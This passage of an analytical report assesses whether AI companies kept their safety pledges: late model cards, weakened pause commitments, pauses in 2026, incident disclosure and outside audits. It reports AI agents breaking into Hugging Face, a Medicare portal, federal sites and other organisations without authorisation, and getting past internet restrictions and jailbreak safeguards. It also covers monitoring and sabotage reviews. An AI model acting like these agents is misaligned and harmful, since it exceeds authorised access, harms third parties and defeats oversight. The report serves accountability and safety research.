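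The answers varied in quality. Google described its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X said its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what the teams did. The researchers rated many promises as only partly met because the companies gave so little detail.

Even the good ratings were based on what companies said about themselves. According to the method appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the researchers assumed good faith and did not check the companies' claims against outside information. The exercise was therefore closer to scoring documents than to testing products. Nobody appears to have tested all 27 companies' products against the accord during the 2024 campaigns.

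The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024. The accord should not get credit for this, because forgers may have had little success anyway and could use tools from companies that had not signed. To measure the accord's effect, researchers would have needed to compare signatories' products with similar ones from other companies, or with the same products before February 2024. The center suggests that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, much like the arrangement that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

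### Missing and late safety reports in 2025

In spring 2025, two White House signatories released new models without the public safety report that critics expected under the pledge.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March as an "experimental" model and called it the company's most capable yet. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that it still had no model card, which critics said broke Google's promises to the White House and at an international summit. On 16 April, about three weeks after the launch, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available and that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Google removed the statement about the dangerous capabilities report from the introduction when it updated the card on 9 May.

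Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". One critic worried that specialised versions, such as a model tuned for cybersecurity, would not get their own results, even though further training can change a model's behaviour considerably.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

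The parliamentarians' case is stronger on the purpose of the promises than on their wording. People were already using the model when the card came out, so it could not help them decide whether to start. But the Seoul text requires transparency in general terms and does not mention model cards, and neither pledge sets a deadline for reporting on an individual model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and did not publish a safety report for it. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and, according to Fortune, pointed to its own reasoning models, such as o3. Whether this is a good excuse depends on the word "current", which the White House text does not define. The promise probably covered GPT-4.1 if "current" means as of July 2023, but it did not if the word means as of the day of release.

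xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that month that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The company does not appear to have explained the delay. It had never signed the White House pledge, so its clearest relevant promise was to be open about how it carried out its Seoul commitments.

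A card can also come out promptly but contain little detail. Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By contrast, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on tests for severe risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

### Launches in 2026

Both Google and xAI later published more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which deals only with severe risks, came out in the same month as the model, November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model would help with weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute still found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, such as the lack of data on whether its models could do AI research.

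The table covers six flagship models from the second half of 2026.

| Model | Launch | System card? | Days from launch to card | Dangerous-capability results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Yes | Probably 7 or fewer | Yes, at least for hacking |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Early September | Yes | Probably 10 or fewer | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
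| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | Yes | 13 or fewer | Unclear |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The intervals are upper limits, and any of these cards may have appeared on launch day. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives only the date of the latest update to Argon's card, 13 October. The limits for Astra and Muse Spark rest on Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a set of 28 trading cards that a newsletter made from developers' model cards and presented on 10 September. The set omits Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4, but it also omits Argon, which has a card, so these omissions are not evidence that the developers published nothing. OpenAI announced two days before Astra's launch that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

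A "yes" in the table gives little information about what a card contains. For example, readers of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card have to look in the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the acceptable uses and for more on the model's limitations. Comparing companies is harder still. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), who made the trading cards, found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things, and that even when they report the same test they may use different versions or settings.

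### What happens before the launch

The dates of a launch and its model card show when a company published its test results, but not when it ran the tests or whether it acted on them. Google may have finished every important test of Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release and only been late in writing them up. Another company could publish a long card on launch day after ignoring its own staff's warnings. People also can't learn how well a developer guards a model's weights by using its chatbot.

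Outsiders also can't test a model that a company decides not to release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, its head of safety systems said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The public knows this only because the Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. If a company shelved a dangerous model without saying so, outsiders couldn't give it credit or tell whether its engineers were still using the model internally.

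## Case histories of promises to pause and to report incidents

A promise to pause does not constrain a company until it wants to train or sell a model that it cannot yet make safe. Case histories can show what companies did as they approached that point. They are a biased sample, because the public usually hears about a pause only after something has gone wrong.

### Old and new wording

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published conditions under which they would stop work on a dangerous model. The table compares their earlier and later wording.

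| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | September 2023: pause training if it outpaces the required safeguards | February 2026: a firm promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| **OpenAI** | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk is still "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: safeguards required while developing a "Critical" model, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
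| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or take other protective steps, if a model reaches a threshold before safeguards are ready | February 2025: the response "may" include a hold |
| **Meta** | February 2025: stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk | By June 2026: weakened or withdrawn, according to the Future of Life Institute |

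Anthropic's promise was the clearest of the four. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures.

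Anthropic kept this promise through three revisions in 2024 and 2025 but changed the rules around it. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that some rules became stricter and others looser. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. It also extended one of its testing intervals from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had left too little time for thorough work.

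On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its third level, ASL-3, so that security no longer had to stop a sophisticated insider from stealing a model. It first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month. Anthropic said that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The explanation is plausible, but the timing made it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had reassessed the risk or cut the requirement to fit the launch.

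### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. It told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In a longer explanation, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
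- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The new policy adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe.

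This is a serious argument against a long pause by a single company, but it would have applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. The point about impossible security is weaker, because a promise to pause is meant for cases where a developer cannot build the safeguards its model needs. If nobody can yet protect a model from a hostile state, the promise becomes harder to keep without the model becoming any safer.

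Anthropic also says that the old policy worked in some respects, since the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to build better filters against weapons requests, which it did at a reasonable cost. By its own account, then, the company kept the promise while the cost was reasonable and withdrew it before reaching the levels where the cost might not be.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic now commits to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protection is as good as theirs.

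Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The ability to help make weapons does not qualify a model as highly capable.

Suppose a new model could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who know how to design a new pathogen, but could not yet run an AI laboratory. Under the old policy, Anthropic could not have trained or released it without safeguards the company considered adequate for that ability. The new policy requires Anthropic to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to such a weapon, and to identify the most worrying threats for policymakers. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry do more, including security good enough to stop well-resourced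 thieves, but does not promise to wait until it has met that standard itself.

Anthropic could still choose to wait. In April 2026 it added a statement that it might pause in other circumstances. The July version says that it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not oblige it to.

In return, Anthropic agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to admit when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead largely because its model adds little to the existing danger, its board and a separate trust that helps choose the board must both approve the report. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk.

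### Broken or changed?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

More accurately, Anthropic changed the promise before it fell due. The company published the new text with its reasons, and said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals continued. Mowshowitz's point about trust still holds, because people who relied on the old promise have learned that the company may withdraw the new ones too.

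The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold, which makes no exception for companies with less careful rivals. Anthropic could reply that the same pledge lets signatories revise their approach if they publish their reasons. If that reply is valid, the Seoul promise does not oblige a company to stop when stopping would put it at a disadvantage.

### Clauses about competitors

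Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

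These conditions narrow the clause. An announcement would tell the public when OpenAI had used the exception, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the other conditions were met.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a more basic complaint, that the new text "isn't much of a commitment", partly because the text did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The review also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about models at the Critical level, a gap that became important in August 2026.

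Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index called the weakening of all four companies' pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". One reviewer, Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

The reviewers are right about the direction of the changes, at least at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where the later text leaves the company more room to continue. Russell claims more than the documents support. Anthropic's policy allows it to release a model it admits is risky, but requires it to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The institute advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the changes. Its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta do not mention pausing. It wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override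 the internal safety group.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team. It reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to getting 20%. Most of these people spoke anonymously, but Leike's public statement supports what they said.

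According to Fortune, the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the promised share. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, it could have kept its promise by giving the team 20,000 from the first day, or a few hundred at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The promise also covered only what the company had at the time. If OpenAI later had a million chips, 20,000 would be just 2% of them.

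The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could claim that later safety work counts towards the total, but it would have to publish how much computing power that work used. In August 2026 it estimated that monitoring its models added about 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. That is a substantial amount, but it is used to supervise models in use rather than for the research OpenAI promised in 2023, so it does not show that the company kept its word.

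### The pauses of 2026

Although the written promises had weakened, several pauses took place in 2026. Most followed incidents involving *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

| What stopped | Trigger | Did a threshold require it? | How long | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a new model, Astra, was dangerous | No, except perhaps for Astra | Two weeks | Ended by 18 August |
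| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The same | Unclear | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: Astra work without stronger security | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level | Probably | From 7 August; the end varied by project | Astra released in September |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most advanced models | An agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September | None cited | 11 days | Resumed 1 October |
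| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within what users had authorised | None cited | Planned for October | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic: outside hacking evaluations and some riskier training | Apparently its own models' breaches during evaluations | No | Several weeks for the training | Unclear |

OpenAI began its summer halt on 20 July by shutting down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company had just discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems and Hugging Face's. It also stopped running advanced models in research settings where they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the affected projects one by one.

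On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, and said the changes had caused "great cost and delays".

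OpenAI's framework did not clearly require this halt. An internal model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had rated Sol High for hacking ability, a level at which development may continue, but the agents did their damage during internal testing. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting it.

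### When a model reached the Critical level

Of these pauses, the one involving Astra best fits the idea behind a safety framework. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. At that level a model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

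Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, so this case is the best evidence that a written threshold made a company stop something before the model had caused any reported harm. However, OpenAI acted less than three weeks after discovering the attack, when it had strong reasons to be careful whatever its framework required.

In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model if necessary. In August 2026 it halted only the projects that lacked the new protections it was still designing. OpenAI could argue that the other projects were already safe enough, but outsiders had no way to check.

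On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. This decision came 25 days after OpenAI's first warning. The company had restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training reached an outside service it should not have been able to use. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes later and a person began to review it three minutes after that, but the company did not stop the run for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

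A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The delay may not have broken this rule, since the monitoring system had rated the severity of some of these incidents too low, but the procedure still failed to stop the run quickly.

OpenAI then paused training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The newspaper reported that the decision came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed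 work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By that count, the pause started on 20 September, five days before the public learned of it.

The public also did not learn that the pause had ended until 23 October, more than three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. During the pause OpenAI had set teams of agents to attack its defences and had fixed the flaws they found. It decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI said that frontier models should now train with no live internet access, and that it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

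The same post says that OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it meets the company's safety standards. OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as its users and developers intended, so a good result for one version did not guarantee a good result for the next. Because OpenAI did not tie the decision to a published threshold, the public cannot tell how far the model fell short or what it would have to do to pass.

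Anthropic's pause is harder to assess. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Neither of its two firm commitments to delay required the pause, since both depend on what competitors have built. Anthropic had, however, said it would consider discretionary pauses of this kind.

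### Did the promises cause the pauses?

OpenAI claimed in September that the summer pause had carried out its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently protect. The commitment may have played a part, but almost any company that found intruders in its network would shut down the affected systems, and OpenAI was also under scrutiny from customers, legislators and the press. A better test would be a long delay that a company's framework required when no incident had embarrassed the company, but there is no clear public example of one.

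The pauses weaken one part of Anthropic's case for changing its policy. OpenAI stopped important work on its own in the summer and still released a leading model in early September, so a company that pauses briefly on its own will not necessarily fall behind its competitors. But OpenAI mostly used the time to repair its security, which took weeks. A company that had to wait for somebody to invent a new safeguard might be stopped for years, and Anthropic fears that this kind of pause would leave the field to less careful developers.

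### When companies reported their incidents

Incident reporting can fail because the company does not notice the incident, does not tell the victim, or does not tell the public. The table separates these stages for the main cases of 2026.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Told the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | 20 or 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
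| OpenAI and an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | By late September |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Meta and another organisation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Early August |

Hugging Face, the victim, went public first, followed by the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in that order. The incidents happened in a different order. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's cases dated back to April, before either of the OpenAI cases in the table. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic and Meta to check their own records, but the order of events alone doesn't prove that.

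OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened at Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July, and the company announced its involvement the next day. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet.

OpenAI's failure was its slow response to earlier warning signs. In late May one of its teams had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. When a related security problem appeared on 5 July, the leaders who dealt with it did not understand how significant those signs were, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. It also found that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging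 Face. It had monitoring of this type at the time but had not applied it to these tests.

OpenAI was slow both to discover the Australian incident and to report it. An agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to the portal and opened some private files. OpenAI found this 54 days later, during a review of its models' past activity, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. The authorities said that the agent had not reached anyone's personal data, which might explain why the company treated the matter as less urgent. But the government could not check that until it knew about the incident. California's 15-day reporting deadline would have passed before OpenAI told the government, although that law would probably not cover an incident of this kind.

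Neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul pledge sets a deadline for telling victims about an attack, so these delays did not clearly break either one. The companies had promised to share information about risks, and they could do that in general terms long after an attack.

On 25 September OpenAI said that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, an agent reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The agencies found no sign that the agents had reached non-public information. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission, one more than the company had first reported. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes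 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI had spent months searching its records for such cases, so that number does not show that it was the most careless developer. In Meta's case, an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A developer may therefore have to search its contractors' records as well as its own to find out what its models have done.

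## What outside testers and auditors have been allowed to check

Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them. To check a company's account, outsiders can carry out an *external evaluation*, which tests the model, or an *audit*, which examines whether the company's controls exist and work. Suppose a developer says that a filter stops its chatbot from helping anyone make a nerve agent. An evaluator would try to get the instructions out of the chatbot, but might never learn that any engineer can disable the filter. An auditor would check whether the filter runs for every customer, who can switch it off and what staff did the last time it failed, but might approve a filter that a clever user can get past.

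### Levels of access

Evaluators and auditors can find only what their access lets them see.

| Access | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Public product** | How the model and its safeguards behave for ordinary users | What the model could do without its safeguards; how the company uses it internally |
| **Earlier access** | The same, while the company can still change the model | Whether the company will release the version it supplied |
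| **Model without safeguards** | What the model could do for someone who removed or got past the filters | How the company makes decisions and guards the model |
| **Internal documents and staff** | Whether the company did what it said, and why | Whatever the company withholds |

An evaluator who has only the public product often can't tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from a lack of knowledge in the model. Testing a version without safeguards would answer that question and would also show what a thief could do with stolen weights. Developers have good reason to be careful about who gets such a version.

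When testers get early access, the developer may still be changing the model. METR was part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, when it tested GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023. According to a statement about that work quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the testers would need to examine the final version and train it further themselves before they could reliably judge its dangerous abilities. The post describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and argues that outside evaluators need formal commitments on access.

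### What governments have tested

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 covered major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested two models before launch, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each.

The reports compared the models with older ones on biology, hacking and software development. o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, against 35% for the best older model. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude and got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic still released the model. This was not unusually reckless, since other companies' models had the same weakness, but it shows that a bad result did not automatically have consequences. The report on Claude came out four weeks after the model's release,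 and the one on o1 about two weeks after, too late to help customers deciding whether to start using the models.

In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their work that year led to changes in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that operates a computer. By OpenAI's account, CAISI found two flaws that an attacker could have used to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the flaws in the released product, so customers were briefly exposed to them. The British institute, which had versions of OpenAI's models without some of their safeguards, reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse.

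CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test an open model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download.

The public has learned much less from the classified hacking test that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order allows 30 days for the government's voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) presents the order as evidence that the administration cares more about cybersecurity and national security than about AI safety in general.

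On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. They have reason to be, because a company that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for a government review of its next model.

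### What METR could see

Anthropic has given METR access to more than its products. METR has reviewed several of the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. "Sabotage" here means a model secretly working against the company or its users. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR had an unredacted copy of the report. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

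METR was much more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had based its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research partly on a survey about how its staff used them. In its *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail, and pointed to earlier research in which people had struggled to answer similar questions accurately. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

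According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep it from the public.

There is no public sign that any of these reviews delayed a release. The two on sabotage came out after the models they concerned, so at most they could affect Anthropic's later decisions. Besides reviewing reports, METR has done some searching for new dangers itself. Its *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise in which METR attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack.

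### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic reported its first progress on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built.

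Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts of what they write. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier so far, has access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

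These rights were hard to negotiate. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, such as a new training method that makes a model much better at research. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish promptly and disclose the limits on their access.

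METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

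The table shows roughly what is missing, which is more than a company's own report usually does. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material, and the public has no way to find out.

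The redactions are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the arrangement in October, when it said it could require only "narrowly defined" redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists these as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The assessment may have had its own terms, but such a broad right lets the company decide how much of the reasoning outsiders can check.

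Anthropic compared its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that banks get whole teams and that examiners have decades of practice. He thought METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. That is a good reason not to treat METR's silence on a subject as approval, though six people who know where to look can still find a serious problem. METR also lacks the legal powers of a bank regulator and can only publish what it finds.

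OpenAI has made less of its progress public, and it is unclear whether any outside evaluator yet has comparable access there.

### Checking a company against its own framework

METR mainly assessed whether Anthropic's arguments in the risk reports were sound, not whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues describe the choices a company would face in commissioning a compliance review, starting with who should conduct it.

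No kind of firm is strong in every respect, so Homewood and colleagues suggested in 2025 that companies could combine an accounting firm with an evaluator or other specialists. The four largest accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but know little about frontier models. Evaluators such as METR know the models but had never done a compliance review at that time. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and in many countries legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, which helps the client more than the public.

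They sort the evidence into four kinds. Suppose a framework requires a test for biological weapons risk before every release.

- *Structural* evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows who is responsible for the test.
- *Procedural* evidence, such as an approval email, shows that someone signed it off.
- *Operational* evidence, such as interviews with the testers, may reveal that they had two days for two weeks' work.
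- *Technical* evidence, such as system logs, shows whether they tested the version that customers got.

A reviewer who saw only the chart and the email would probably pass the company. Interviews might not help if employees feared for their jobs, so Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection.

The company must also decide what to publish. It could say nothing, announce the review, publish a summary or publish a detailed report with the changes it plans to make. Homewood and colleagues describe versions of varying thoroughness, and a company could truthfully advertise either the least or the most thorough as an independent review. In the least thorough, an accounting firm reads high-level documents once, and the company announces the review without having to act on it. In the most thorough, the reviewers use all four kinds of evidence every year, the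 public gets a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

Companies have a legitimate worry about security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents through third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the danger by making reviewers read documents on the premises and recording which files they open.

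By 2025 two companies, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission compliance reviews. It is unclear whether either has published one. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that contained its promise.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies promised something close to a compliance review in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both the 2023 White House pledge and the Seoul commitments, are not among the six.

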